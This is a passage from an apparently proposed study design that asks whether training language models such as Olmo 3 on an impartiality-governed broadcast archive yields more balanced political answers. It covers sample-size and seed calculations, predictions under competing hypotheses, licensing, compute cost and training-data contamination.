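Politics also changed, for example with the end of the Cold War. American newspapers were never under the doctrine, so we can use them to estimate how much reporting would have changed anyway. Suppose models trained on the earlier broadcasts give balanced answers 46% of the time and those trained on the later ones 41%, while the figures for newspapers from the same years are 40% and 38%. The share fell by 5 points with broadcasts and 2 with newspapers, so the end of the doctrine might account for the other 3 points.

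This estimate combines four groups of models, so it needs about twice as many models in each group to be as precise as a two-group comparison. The doctrine let stations provide balance elsewhere in their schedules, so ending it may have changed individual transcripts very little.

### How many questions and models

A trial should be able to detect a fairly small effect, such as a rise in the share of balanced answers from 40% to 45%. By the standard formula, the number of questions for each of two models is

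*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares. The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The result is 7.84 × 0.4875 ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,530 questions.

This calculation assumes that one model can represent each kind of text, but two models trained on the same archive in a different order will give balanced answers at different rates. The trial therefore needs several models per set, each trained with a different random seed, the number that determines the order of the text and other chance choices. The table shows how many models each set needs if every model answers 1,000 separate questions.

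| Typical variation between seeds (standard deviation) | Models needed for each set of text |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 4 |
| 2 points | 6 |
| 4 points | 13 |

Asking each model more questions can't make up for training with too few random seeds. If balance scores vary by two points from seed to seed, a single pair of models could differ by three points or more by chance, even if each answered a million questions. Nobody has published a figure for how much balance scores vary between seeds, so a pilot with a few seeds should come first.

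The trial also compares the archive with four other sets, which creates four chances of a false alarm. Using a stricter threshold to allow for this raises the number of models needed per set from six to eight, or 40 in all. Questions on the same topic provide less information than questions on different topics, so five versions of each of 200 questions would not count as 1,000 separate questions. Detecting a two-point effect would take about six times as many models.

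### What each position predicts

The table gives the expected results after post-training, compared with the models trained on random web text.

| Added text | If the archive teaches balance | If post-training decides | If the archive passes on a viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governed archive | More balanced answers on contested questions, with settled facts still settled | No lasting difference | Both parties' cases, but without the views the newsroom neglected |
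| Partisan newspapers | A smaller gain or none | No lasting difference | Omissions that reflect the newspapers' own assumptions |
| One-sided archive | Most of the archive's gain disappears | No lasting difference | The same neglected views still missing |
| Random web text | The baseline | About the same as the other four | The baseline, with no omissions specific to the broadcaster |
| Editorial code | Some gain, but less than from the archive | No lasting difference | No newsroom omissions, because it contains no reports |

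The models trained on newspapers are the most important check on the claim that archives teach balance. If the archive raised the share of balanced answers from 40% to 47% and newspapers raised it to 46%, the gain would be due more to professional news, or to text that presents both sides, than to impartiality rules. If newspapers raised it only to 41% and the one-sided archive left it at 40%, there would be strong evidence that the rules caused the archive's gain.

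People who credit post-training for a model's balance can accept large differences between the models before that stage. They expect the differences to shrink afterwards and the extra even-handed examples to matter more than any of the five sets. A seven-point gain from the archive that lasted under both kinds of post-training would be evidence against their view.

The main evidence that the archive passes on a viewpoint would be the views a model leaves out. Compared with the web-text models, a model trained on the archive might present the government's and the opposition's cases on the boiler ban more often but mention full state funding less often. That result would support both the first and the third position. A rise in false balance on settled questions would count against the first position, even if answers to contested questions improved.

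### Rights, cost, transcripts and earlier exposure

Researchers would need permission from the broadcaster and the newspapers. The broadcaster might also object to the one-sided archive, which would consist of deliberately distorted versions of its reports. If the licences kept the text private, other researchers could check the models' answers but not repeat the training.

The computing cost is modest by the field's standards. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so training a 7-billion-parameter model on 5 billion tokens takes about 2.1 × 10²⁰ operations. A processor that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 146 hours per model. Forty models would take 5,800 processor-hours, or about $17,500 at $3 an hour. Post-training all of them twice and paying journalists to check a sample of the answers could easily cost more.

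This trial would cost little because it adds the archive late in training. It would therefore not show what an archive does when a developer mixes it in from the start. Testing that would require a full pretraining run on 5.9 trillion tokens for each model, which would take nearly 1,200 times as long.

Transcripts would add errors that newspaper articles don't have, especially about who is speaking. Starting with web articles would avoid these errors but leave out interviews and phone-ins.

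Olmo 3's earlier exposure to BBC reporting is the hardest problem to remove. The model was probably trained on some BBC reports, as well as copies and summaries of others, so the trial could understate the archive's effect. Researchers could search Olmo 3's public training data for the archive's sentences, using exact matching as OLMoTrace does, and drop the reports they find there. They could also use reports published after its training data ends. Exact matching would miss paraphrases, and neither step would undo what the model has already learned.

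Training small models from scratch would deal with this more fully, because the researchers could remove the broadcaster's pages and close copies before training and then add each of the five sets. Training a one-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens would take about 420 processor-hours, so 40 models would take roughly 17,000. Models this small may write too poorly about politics for their balance to be judged, so the trial would probably need both the small models and Olmo 3.
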